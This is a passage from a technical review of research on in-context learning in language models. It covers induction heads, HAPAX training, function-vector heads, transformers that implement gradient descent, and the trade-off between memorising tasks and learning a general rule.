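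To make this precise, Hahn and Goyal imagine that a grammar generates every document by combining such operations. The description length D of a task is the number of pieces the grammar needs to express it. A second quantity, Rₙ, measures how much more complicated it is to repeat an operation on n different things than to do it once. For an ideal next-token predictor trained on these documents, they prove that

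$$\sum_{m=1}^{n}P(\text{error on the }m\text{th item})\;\le\;C\,(R_n+D)$$

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the task or on n. In words, the expected number of mistakes over the whole prompt is limited by the complexity of the task plus the complexity of repetition. If the limit came to six mistakes, the predictor might get most of the first ten items wrong, but it would get at least 94 of the first 100 right on average. If the grammar has a simple way to say "do this for each of the following", Rₙ stays small and the error rate falls towards zero as the prompt grows.

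The proof works because the predictor favours short explanations. A list of countries and capitals could be a random string of words, or it could alternate between capitals and largest cities. Giving the capital every time is a simpler explanation than either, and its advantage grows with each example. Each mistake also gives the predictor information about the task, so it eventually stops making them.

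Hahn and Goyal's theory allows an open-ended set of possible tasks, whereas in the theory of Xie's group the predictor chooses from a fixed set of concepts. Hahn and Goyal point out that Xie's theory also relies on repetition, because it assumes that similar text about different people or places tends to appear together. Their theory can accommodate Rong's prompt, which labelled sports as animals. Unnatural labels make the examples less probable and slow learning, but a good enough predictor should eventually follow the labels.

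To test the idea on real transformers, they generated documents with random programs that could loop over objects and apply functions to them. A model with 85 million weights trained on these documents learned to apply a function from examples almost perfectly, and did better than chance at classification tasks. It could also combine two functions that had never appeared in the same document. When trained only on lists of inputs and outputs, which look more like few-shot prompts, the same model could do the first task but none of the others.

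This is good evidence that variety matters, but the documents were far more repetitive than ordinary prose. Each loop ran through ten objects, which made repetition about as easy to learn as possible. We don't know how small Rₙ is for real text, and with short prompts the bound may be too loose to guarantee anything.

### When co-occurrence is enough

Some few-shot tasks may need much less than example-like patterns in the training text. Wibisono and Wang studied a simple older model called a continuous bag of words, which predicts a missing word from the other words in a sentence and ignores their order. Given "France Paris Japan Tokyo Peru", it can answer "Lima" without using the prompt's pair structure, just because Lima and Peru often appear in the same sentences.

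They proved that this works under certain conditions, and that the examples in the prompt can sometimes help too. If each training sentence contains either several capitals or several currencies, the capitals in the prompt make another capital more likely than a currency. But the model does this using only which words appear together, without learning a rule.

Llama 2 showed signs of a similar reliance on familiar associations. Given six countries and their capitals in the prompt, it named the next country's capital correctly 96 per cent of the time when the capital was also the country's largest city, but only 58 per cent of the time when it wasn't. This gap may simply arise because the largest city is a plausible wrong answer. Wibisono and Wang also note that their proof doesn't show that transformers learn in context this way.

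In a further experiment, they trained a small transformer and the simpler model on the same artificial sentences about countries. A country's capital could appear anywhere in a sentence, while its three-letter Olympic code always came straight after the country's name. With five examples in the prompt, the transformer gave the right code 99 per cent of the time and the right capital only 7 per cent. The simpler model scored 79 per cent on codes and 65 per cent on capitals. With one example it had scored 81 per cent on capitals, so the extra examples reduced its accuracy.

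The transformer did well only where the training sentences had the same layout as the prompt. In another test, every training sentence began with one member of a pair and ended with the other, and transformers failed completely on prompts that put the two side by side. They could learn patterns such as "abacdc" when blocks of irrelevant tokens fell between the two halves, but most failed when a single irrelevant token could fall inside either half.

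These results favour the idea that models need templates in their training text, since learning which words go together wasn't enough for the transformers. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar failure in a two-layer transformer trained on artificial sentences that stated eight kinds of fact about 256 subjects. The model learned the facts, but it relied on the wording of each sentence to determine which kind of fact came next. When a prompt showed the kind of fact only through examples, the model couldn't infer which kind to give.

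## The view that in-context learning grows out of copying

The simplest repeated pattern in ordinary text is a phrase that occurs twice. Names, technical terms and lines of code often recur within a document, so a model can lower its loss by predicting that whatever followed a word last time will follow it again. Some researchers think few-shot learning developed from this kind of copying.

### How a transformer copies

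Transformers use context through components called attention heads. At each position in the text, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over the positions so far and brings in information mainly from those with the most weight. The heads are arranged in layers, and later layers can use the results of earlier ones.

Take the sequence "Mr Dursley smiled. Mr" and suppose that each word is one token. Olsson and colleagues explain how two heads in different layers can work together to predict the next word:

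1. The first head adds to each position a record of the word before it. The position of "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mr" came just before.
2. At the final "Mr", the second head compares the current word with these records. The record at "Dursley" matches, so that position gets most of the weight.
3. The second head then raises the probability of the word at that position, "Dursley".

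Researchers call the pair an induction circuit and the second head an induction head. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for this, because the second step uses the result of the first.

The circuit stores no facts about Mr Dursley and works for any tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training. This makes it a promising answer to the distribution gap. Copying helps a model predict ordinary text, and a general rule for copying also works on prompts that look nothing like it.

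To find induction heads, researchers give a model s random tokens and then the same tokens again. They score each head by how much weight it puts on the right position:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1}A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

Here A with subscripts s+i and i+1 is the head's attention weight from position s+i to position i+1. A perfect induction head would score 1.

### The hypothesis of 2022

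Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They used "in-context learning" in a broad sense and measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th.

Early in training, this difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed. In most of the models, the jump came between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither the jump nor induction heads. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, models that had passed through this window were better at completing "Dursleys", but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

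Exact copying can't translate a new phrase, so the hypothesis also needs softer matching, in which a head finds something similar to the current text and uses what followed it. In a model with 13 billion weights, the researchers found heads that did this as well as copying random sequences. When a sentence was repeated in English, French and German, one head attended to the words in the earlier versions that matched the next word. Another handled lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number showed whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65 per cent of its attention went to earlier lines with the same kind of pairing.

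A head like this could explain Rong's sorting test. If the head attends from "hockey" to an earlier line about tennis and copies that line's label, it produces "animal", regardless of what the model has learned about sports.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the two-layer circuit can match contexts by degree and combine evidence from longer and shorter matches. This makes softer matching more plausible, though matching token strings is still far from treating hockey and tennis as alike.

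Olsson and colleagues had much stronger evidence for small models than for large ones. They studied models of up to six layers that contained only attention, without the layers that ordinary transformers use to process each position separately. When they disabled the induction heads in these models, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. Disabling heads also reduced it in ordinary transformers of the same depth, but they considered this only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most of it. They also changed the architecture so that a single layer could copy. One-layer models then showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before.

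These experiments are causal, but for their full-scale models, which had 13 million to 13 billion weights, the researchers had only correlations and individual examples. They had about 15 snapshots of each model, so a match in timing is weaker evidence. They also pointed out that models might learn to combine layers in general at this stage, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. Riechers and colleagues saw the same abrupt change in a recurrent network trained on their Dursley and Wonka text, so a sudden jump doesn't by itself show that a model has formed induction heads.

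Disabling heads in a finished model shows that the model needs them at that stage, but as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, points out, it doesn't show that in-context learning developed because the heads formed. To test whether it did, researchers have to change the training.

### Training a model with less reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did this with a method they call HAPAX, after the Greek term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Their model reads ordinary text, but the loss skips every token that an induction circuit could have predicted. More exactly, it skips position j if the pair of tokens ending there has already occurred:

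$$(x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\quad\text{for some earlier position } i$$

In "Mr Dursley smiled. Mr Dursley", the second "Dursley" wouldn't count, because "Mr Dursley" has appeared before. The second "Mr" would still count.

The researchers trained two models with a billion weights each from scratch on the same 41.7 billion tokens. One was trained normally, and the other, the HAPAX model, was trained with this rule, which masked 31.7 per cent of the tokens. By the end, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than the normal model's. Having fewer scored tokens doesn't explain the drop, because a control model with the same number of tokens masked at random had 93.5 per cent accuracy after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7 for the normal model and 13.3 for the HAPAX model.

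They then tested both models on 34 tasks that require more than picking a word out of the query, such as giving a country's capital or a verb's past tense. Each prompt had five demonstrations. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. In the last two columns, the researchers kept the correct answer to the query out of the demonstrations.

| Kind of task (number of tasks) | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
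|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation of words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

In the standard setting, the HAPAX model did almost as well as the normal one overall. On most tasks, accuracy rose as the number of demonstrations went from one to five, so the models were using the prompt. With the answer kept out, the two models also began to improve at about the same point in training. If few-shot learning had depended heavily on copying, the HAPAX model should have done much worse or learned much later.

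Keeping the answer out of the demonstrations matters because some tasks have very few possible answers, so a model can score well by repeating one it has seen. The normal model named a musician's instrument correctly 23.9 per cent of the time in the standard setting, but almost never when the answer was missing from the demonstrations.

The scores of 22.1 and 15.1 don't show that the HAPAX model is the better learner. HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also teaches the model to avoid repetition, because at every position that still counts, the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one is by construction a wrong answer. Avoiding repetition helps in a test where the right answer is never one that the prompt has already given. Of the ten heads in the HAPAX model that best matched earlier text, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

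The same bias could explain why the HAPAX model did badly on sentence-level tasks in the standard setting, since labels such as "positive" recur throughout those prompts. It scored 17.4 per cent on a sentiment task, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two labels. A HAPAX model with 2.8 billion weights scored 28.8 per cent on this task in the standard setting and 86.7 per cent when the answer was kept out of the prompt. With only two labels, a model can answer correctly in the second case just by avoiding the label it has seen.

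### How far the test goes

The main results come from one training run per condition. Şahin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other random seeds, on different hardware and with different numerical precision, and saw similar patterns. At 2.8 billion weights, the HAPAX model scored 25.2 per cent in the standard setting, against 23.0 for the normal model. With the answer kept out, the HAPAX model scored 30.3 per cent, against 18.4 for the normal model.

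Absolute accuracy was low, especially on translation. Neither billion-parameter model scored above 12 per cent on any language, so the translation results are weak evidence of how a capable model learns. If copying matters mainly for harder tasks, these models may have been too weak to show it.

HAPAX also reduced copying without eliminating it. After 5,000 training steps the model could hardly repeat random sequences, but it later recovered some of the ability. One of its 128 attention heads reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model. This may be partly because the first step of the circuit is useful for other purposes. When the researchers gave an untrained network the output of a trained layer that records previous words, some of the network's random heads began to favour the right positions.

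The rule also leaves in near-copies, such as "National" with and without a space in front. In a stricter version, the researchers masked pairs of similar tokens too, which removed 52.5 per cent of the text from the loss. Copying then fell by 89 per cent, but average few-shot accuracy also fell, to 10.9 per cent in the standard setting and 12.8 per cent with the answer kept out. The copying that the original rule left in may have been important for few-shot accuracy, or masking half the text may have removed too much else. Şahin and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and point out that translation still improved, from 4.3 per cent to 7.9 per cent. Their random-masking control used only the lower proportion, so it can't show which explanation is right.

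### What the loss-difference score measures

The HAPAX results also cast doubt on the measure behind the 2022 hypothesis. In the normal model, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens rose suddenly, as Olsson and colleagues had found. In the HAPAX model, this difference fell during training, even as the model learned to do few-shot tasks. In the two extra runs, it settled at about 0.42 nats for the normal models and fell below zero for the HAPAX models.

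Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score using only texts in which copying couldn't predict either token. The normal model no longer showed a sudden jump, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's. So the usual score mostly reflects copying, at least in models of this size. This may help explain why the score was nearly the same for small and large models in 2022. A two-layer network can already copy well, so extra size may add little to the part of the score that comes from copying.

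Chen and colleagues later varied the amount of repetitive text in training and described their results as direct causal evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning. But they tested in-context learning in the broad sense, where we should expect a link with copying.

### Heads that carry information about the task

If induction heads don't do most of the work in few-shot prompts, other heads may. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function-vector heads, whose output seems to encode which task the demonstrations show. To find these heads, researchers first record a head's average output on normal prompts for a task, such as giving antonyms. Then they shuffle the answers in the demonstrations, which makes the prompt uninformative, and put the recorded output back in. The head's score is the resulting rise in the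 probability of the correct answer y:

$$\text{score}=p(y\mid\text{shuffled prompt, output restored})-p(y\mid\text{shuffled prompt})$$

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They disabled heads by replacing their output with an average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. Disabling induction heads at first seemed to reduce accuracy somewhat. But heads that score highly as induction heads tend to score fairly highly as function-vector heads, and vice versa, so they repeated the experiment while sparing the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially even when they spared the top induction heads.

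Disabling function-vector heads does damage partly by definition, since these are the heads that most help a model recover the right answer in few-shot prompts. The small effect of disabling the other induction heads is more informative. By contrast, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the loss-difference score in all but the smallest models, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

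Copying may still help function-vector heads develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores and later lost them, but the researchers found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that copying could be an early stage in the development of function-vector heads, though some never went through it. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did.

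The HAPAX model is a partial test of this idea. It developed function-vector heads without a sudden increase in induction heads, and disabling the function-vector heads hurt its few-shot accuracy. So a model can learn in context without the abrupt stage, but it is still unknown whether it could do so without any copying.

Two other studies found that induction heads contribute more. Sabry and Belz, who mixed repeated random snippets into the training text, also disabled the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer. In their billion-weight model trained only on natural text, this reduced average accuracy on simple tasks by 19.5 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent when they disabled random heads. In the model trained with repeated snippets, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy by 14.5 per cent. They conclude that strengthening a mechanism doesn't necessarily make a model depend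 on it more. Some of their tasks, such as choosing the first item in a list, have the answer in the prompt, so copying ought to help. Sabry and Belz also didn't separate induction heads from function-vector heads.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard 3-billion-weight model with two variants. One started small and grew by duplicating its layers, and the other ran some of its layers twice. Disabling the strongest induction heads damaged few-shot performance more in both variants than in the standard model, while function-vector heads remained important. Duplicating layers had spread early induction heads through the network. So how much a model relies on copying seems to depend partly on how developers build it.

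### What copying can still explain

Copying remains a good explanation when the answer is already in the prompt. The normal billion-parameter model picked the first of three listed items 94.9 per cent of the time, and the HAPAX model 19.1 per cent. When finding a person's name in a sentence, they scored 72.0 and 19.9. Classification prompts are similar because their labels recur. However, HAPAX exaggerates the role of copying here by teaching models to avoid repetition. These are common uses of few-shot prompting. They include prompts with invented labels, like Rong's, which theories based on recognising a familiar task had the most trouble explaining.

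Copying also helps a great deal in predicting ordinary text. Şahin and colleagues first tried to suppress it by penalising the attention pattern of induction heads, but the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they reset strong induction heads in a smaller model to random weights, that model developed about three times as many of them as a normal model.

Exact copying explains much less about tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt. The softer matching that Olsson and colleagues described could still contribute, because HAPAX masks the loss only on tokens that an exact match would predict. If a translation head finds the French word for "temple" by attending to the English one, training still reinforces that head the first time the French word appears.

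## The view that a general learning rule is easier to acquire than a list of tasks

When the answer to a query isn't in the prompt, a model can't copy it, but it might recognise a familiar task or work out a rule from the demonstrations, as a statistician fits a line to data. Working out a rule would explain how models handle new tasks, but only if a network with fixed weights can do it and training tends to produce a network that does. Some researchers think training produces such networks because one general learning rule is easier to learn than separate knowledge of every task.

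### Learning from examples with fixed weights

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on the regression problems described earlier, with 20 hidden coefficients in each prompt. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the model's error was 0.02 with 20 examples, just enough to determine the coefficients, and 0.0006 with 40.

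The model can't have done this by remembering coefficients from training. It had seen 32 million sets of them, but using the best match for each test prompt would have given an error of about 0.2. When the researchers used only 10,000 sets in training, the error stayed close to the original model's, although the best match would then have given about 0.5. A network of this size could probably have stored the 200,000 numbers in those 10,000 sets, but it seems to have learned a general method instead.

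The same approach worked for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. After 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-fitting program, though the transformer had the advantage of training on trees of exactly this kind. But when the researchers tripled the size of the inputs in the regression problems, the transformer's error with 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58, whereas least squares would still have given the exact answer.

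Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) asked in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* which method such networks use. They proved that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out a step of gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks. With more internal memory, it can update an exact solution one example at a time. When they compared a trained transformer with textbook methods on noise-free problems, its answers were much closer to least squares than to a single gradient step. The best match varied with the network's depth and the noise in the data, and the largest networks behaved like ideal Bayesian predictors. The researchers could also read estimates of the hidden coefficients from the later layers. Trained transformers therefore seem to fit a model to the examples, though not necessarily by gradient descent.

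### How attention can take a gradient step

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found a much simpler construction, which needs only one attention head. A head compares a query vector q with a key vector k at each earlier position, and adds up the value vectors v in proportion to how well they match. Ordinary attention first turns the matches into positive weights that sum to 1, a step called softmax. Linear attention leaves this step out:

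$$\text{output}=\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q)$$

Now suppose that we want to fit coefficients w to the examples by gradient descent, starting from w = 0. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a compact version of the calculation. With step size η, the first step gives

$$w_1=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$$

and the prediction for a new input x is

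$$w_1^\top x=\sum_i (\eta\,y_i)\,(x_i^\top x)$$

This is the linear attention formula with each example's input as the key, its output times η as the value, and the new input as the query. The head gives the same answer as a regression after one step of training, without explicitly computing the coefficients.

For example, suppose the hidden rule is to triple the first number and add the second. The prompt contains two examples, (1, 0) giving 3 and (0, 1) giving 1, and ends with the query (2, 1). The query matches the first example with strength 2 and the second with strength 1. With η = 1, the head outputs 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, which is correct.

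A single step is often not enough. If we add a third example, in which (1, 1) gives 4, the estimated coefficients become η times (7, 5). No step size makes these equal to (3, 1), even though the new example fits the rule. A network with more layers can take more steps.

To see whether training finds this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on problems with ten inputs and ten examples. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step, and blending its weights with the hand-built ones did not change the loss. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also corrected for the overlap between inputs that distorts the answer above. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* proves that, for regression data of this kind, the hand-built solution has the lowest loss a single linear layer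 can reach.

von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained networks as mesa-optimizers, a term for optimisers that emerge inside a trained network. They suggest that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, but they expect their results on linear attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

### Whether language models work this way

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the idea to GPT models. If we ignore softmax, a head's output splits into a part that comes from the query's own text and a part that comes from the demonstrations:

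$$\text{output}\approx(W_0+\Delta W)\,q,\qquad \Delta W=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{demonstrations}}v_i k_i^\top$$

Here W₀ is the matrix the head would in effect apply without demonstrations. Adding demonstrations has the same result as changing that matrix by ΔW, so Dai and colleagues call in-context learning "implicit finetuning".

One study compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples, using models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights and six classification datasets. Fine-tuning corrected some of the answers that each model got wrong without examples. Prompting with the examples corrected 86 per cent of those same answers for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. Prompting and fine-tuning also moved the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, where 1 would mean the same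 direction and random changes scored about zero.

This is modest evidence. With demonstrations, the models answered about 76 per cent of queries correctly, so a large overlap was likely anyway. Accuracy also differed greatly between the two methods. On one sentiment test, the smaller model scored 70.5 per cent with no examples, 73.9 after fine-tuning and 92.7 with demonstrations. If prompting with demonstrations were the same process as fine-tuning, it shouldn't have done so much better.

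In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish two easily confused claims: that some set of weights makes a transformer imitate gradient descent, and that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. The regression studies support only the first, because the researchers in those studies trained their networks explicitly on demonstrations or built the weights by hand.

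Shen and colleagues also found several mismatches with real models:

- In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the hand-built key and query matrices would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros. The real matrices have far fewer values near zero.
- The construction scales its output by the number of examples, and nothing in it explains how a model would know that number.
- GPT-J's accuracy on a news classification task stayed roughly level over a stretch of training while its weights kept changing, so the ability doesn't depend on one special set of weights.
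- Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but the predictions of LLaMA-7B changed when the researchers reordered eight demonstrations.

The argument about zeros seems the weakest, because the same computation written in different coordinates would have few zeros. The argument about order is stronger, though the fine-tuning in Dai's study used one example at a time, so its result could also depend on order. Shen and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B and found that the two methods changed the model's output probabilities differently. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

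Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, keep the idea of an implicit weight change but don't need to drop softmax. In a transformer, an attention layer passes its output to a small feed-forward network, whose first step multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for the query alone and a′ the output when the demonstrations are there too. Then define

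$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a'-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), so (W + ΔW)a equals Wa′. The network would therefore give exactly the same output without the demonstrations if its weights changed by ΔW.

However, this holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, which can't learn anything useful from demonstrations. Dherin and colleagues also acknowledge that any series of weight changes can be written as gradient descent on some loss. And ΔW depends on the query, whereas a fine-tuned model uses the same weights for every query. Their better evidence for real learning comes from regression problems, where the implicit weight changes closely resembled those from fine-tuning and lowered the error similarly.

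All of these studies show how a network with fixed weights could learn from examples, but none explains why training on text would produce such a network.

### When one rule costs less than many tasks

Gwern argued in 2020 that a general method eventually takes less room to store than a long list of cases. Researchers have since tested this idea by training small networks on different numbers of tasks.

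Raventós and others (2023) trained transformers on regression problems. As Francesco Cagnetta and Casper Christensen summarise the result in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, transformers trained on few tasks could only memorise them, while those trained on enough tasks learned to solve new ones. Raventós and others call this ability non-Bayesian because the networks generalised beyond the tasks in the training mixture, as networks also did in the experiments by Panwar's group.

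Singh and others (2023) found that in-context learning can also be temporary. Their networks learned in context and then gradually stopped doing so, while the training loss was still falling. This is easier to explain if a general method is a temporary stage, later replaced by something that fits the training data better, than if in-context learning is simply the best way to lower the loss.

Wurgaft and others (2025) describe both findings as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They model a network's behaviour as a weighted average of two predictors, one that has memorised the training tasks and one that generalises. The weights depend on how well each predictor fits the data and how complicated it is. Suppose, hypothetically, that the memorising predictor lowers the loss by 0.01 nats per token but takes 10,000 more nats to describe. The trade-off then favours it only after a million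 tokens. With more tasks, its description gets longer, and the general rule is favoured for longer.

Cagnetta and Christensen object that this account assumes a preference for simple solutions and has to estimate some of its quantities by fitting them to the networks' behaviour. It is therefore better at describing when networks switch strategy than at explaining why.

### Two circuits in competition

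In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the internals of two-layer transformers trained on sequences that each came from a Markov chain, a process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A chain with ten symbols has a ten-by-ten table of probabilities. A network can predict the next symbol by counting which symbols have followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. It can also identify which training chain produced the sequence and use a stored table of that chain's probabilities. The second method needs less context but doesn't help with new chains.

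The number of chains in the training data determined what happened:

| Training chains | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It memorised the chains and never learned to predict new ones well |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It learned to count, then memorised the chains and got worse on new ones |
| More than about 7,000 | It learned to count and should keep doing so |

The networks used a different circuit for each strategy. The counting networks had a form of induction head that averages over everything that has followed the current symbol. In the memorising networks, the second layer averaged information from the whole sequence into a vector that identified the chain. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from a different chain, the network predicted as if the sequence came from that other chain.

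The lower threshold comes from competition between the circuits. The counting circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer with more chains. Once one circuit predicts better, the network relies on it more, and the other gets a weaker training signal. To test this explanation, Gibson and colleagues slowed the development of the counting circuit without changing the architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain it was processing, the threshold rose tenfold. Near the threshold, networks with the same data but different random starting weights could end up either counting or memorising. So the loss and the data don't fully determine whether a network learns to generalise.

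The data also helped the counting circuit form. On average, these chains are slightly more likely than chance to return to the symbol before the current one. This regularity makes it useful for the first layer to attend to the previous symbol, which is half of the circuit, before the other half exists. When the researchers removed the regularity, this attention grew more slowly at first.

The upper threshold seems to exist because the network can't store so many tables. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns the vector into predictions cut the threshold tenfold. But the figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from how long memorisation took with fewer chains, and a second method gave about 5,000.

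### Documents from random topics

In October 2026, Cagnetta and Christensen published a theory that predicts how much data each strategy needs, without fitting any parameters to the networks' behaviour. Their artificial documents are like the coin flips described earlier, but with K-sided dice instead of coins. Each of the D topics is a randomly chosen probability distribution over K words. A program generates each of the N training documents by picking a topic at random and drawing T words from it independently.

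This world has two optimal predictors. One is for a reader who knows all the topics and expects the document to be about one of them. After t words, in which word b has appeared C_b times, it gives word a the probability

$$q(a)=\sum_{z=1}^{D}\gamma_z\,p_z(a),\qquad \gamma_z\propto\prod_{b=1}^{K}p_z(b)^{C_b}$$

Here p_z(a) is the probability of the word under topic z, and γ_z is the probability that the document is about that topic. Cagnetta and Christensen call this the specialised predictor. They avoid the word "memorising" because the predictor stores topics, not documents.

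The other predictor is for a document on a topic that wasn't in the training data. It adds 1 to the number of times each word has appeared:

$$r(a)=\frac{C_a+1}{t+K}$$

With two words, this is Laplace's rule for coins. With 32 words, a word that appeared three times among the first ten gets 4/42, or about 0.10, and a word that hasn't appeared gets 1/42, or about 0.02. The rule doesn't refer to any topic, so it works equally well on familiar and new topics.

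The specialised predictor adapts to familiar topics much faster than the counting rule. With 512 topics, it needs about ln 512 ≈ 6 words to identify the right one. The counting rule must estimate the whole distribution from the document, and its excess loss is about (K−1)/(2t) per word once t is well above K. With a vocabulary of K = 32 words, the excess is still about 0.1 nats per word at the end of a 128-word document.

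But the specialised predictor depends on topics that a network has to learn from the corpus. If N documents of T words are spread evenly over D topics, each topic gets about NT/D words. We can use this number in place of t in the counting rule's excess loss:

$$\frac{K-1}{2\,(NT/D)}=\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}$$

This is the average extra loss per word from having to learn the topics. Cagnetta and Christensen prove it for an ideal Bayesian learner with a large corpus, so on average no other learner can do better. The numerator is the number of parameters in the list of topics. With K = 32 and D = 512, each topic has 31 free parameters because its 32 probabilities must add up to 1, so the 512 topics have 15,872 in total.

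The counting rule is much easier to learn. A network has no built-in restriction that a word's count should affect only that word's own probability, so it has to learn how each of the 32 counts affects each of the 32 probabilities. This takes about K² = 1,024 numbers (1,055 exactly). The extra loss is about K²/(2NT), however many topics there are.

### Why the counting rule comes first and is later lost

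A network benefits from a strategy once the strategy's advantage over guessing is greater than the extra loss from learning it with limited data. For 128-word documents, a rough calculation from these formulas suggests that the counting rule lowers the loss by about 0.22 nats per word compared with treating all words as equally likely, and that knowing the topics lowers it by about 0.36. The extra loss from limited data is about 4/N for the counting rule and 62/N for the topics.

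| Training documents | Counting rule: saving minus cost | Specialised predictor: saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | none |
| 100 | 0.18 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The formulas are accurate only for large corpora, so "none" means only that there is far too little text to learn the topics. The counting rule becomes useful after about 20 documents. The specialised predictor starts to become available once the corpus has more than about DK words, which here is 16,384 words or 128 documents. It eventually gives a lower loss than the counting rule on training topics, so further training favours it. The network then does worse on new topics because it treats them as if they were among the 512 training topics.

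Adding topics delays the specialised predictor but not the counting rule, so the period of in-context learning grows in proportion to D. For this vocabulary and document length, there is no such period with fewer than roughly 70 topics.

Cagnetta and Christensen tested the theory on single-block transformers, choosing the best size and training settings for each dataset. When they plotted the loss against NT/(DK), the number of training words per topic parameter, the curves for different datasets coincided, and the excess loss shrank at the predicted rate. On new topics, performance first improved at a point that didn't depend on D, then worsened when the corpus reached about DK words. The transformer mentioned earlier that failed on new topics did worse on them than if it had treated all words as equally likely. The one trained on thousands of topics followed the counting rule on both old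 and new topics.

The theory is about the amount of training data, whereas Singh and others studied the length of training, but the experiments suggest that the two are linked. Cagnetta and Christensen's main comparison used the version of each network that did best on familiar topics. When they instead used the version that did best on new topics, the decline with large corpora disappeared. So networks with plenty of data still learned the counting rule at some point in training and later lost it. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that this loss is inevitable as the corpus grows unless something limits the network's size or training time, but they leave the details of the training process to future work.

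### What would have to hold for web text

These are tiny artificial worlds, and several things would have to be true for the result to apply to language models.

In the topic model, the fading happens because N increases while D stays fixed. Avoiding it on the web would require the number of tasks to grow with the corpus, and new documents do bring new subjects, formats and authors. If the number of tasks grows as fast as the text, a model may never have enough data to specialise in all of them. It would probably specialise in common tasks and keep a general method for rare ones, much as networks trained on characters with skewed frequencies memorised the common characters and still learned new ones in context.

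A single rule would also have to serve many tasks. The counting rule suits every topic because all the topics come from the same simple distribution. It isn't obvious what single rule would cover translation, arithmetic and naming capitals. Two candidates are copying and, as Hahn and Goyal propose, combining familiar operations. A more flexible rule would have more parameters and so take longer to learn.

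The rule would have to improve predictions on ordinary text often enough for training to find it. The counting rule helps with nearly every word, but learning a task from examples helps only in places such as lists, tables and repeated templates. In the theory, the amount of text needed to learn a rule is inversely proportional to how much the rule improves prediction per word, on average. Language models are trained on enormous corpora, but nobody has measured this improvement for learning a task from examples.

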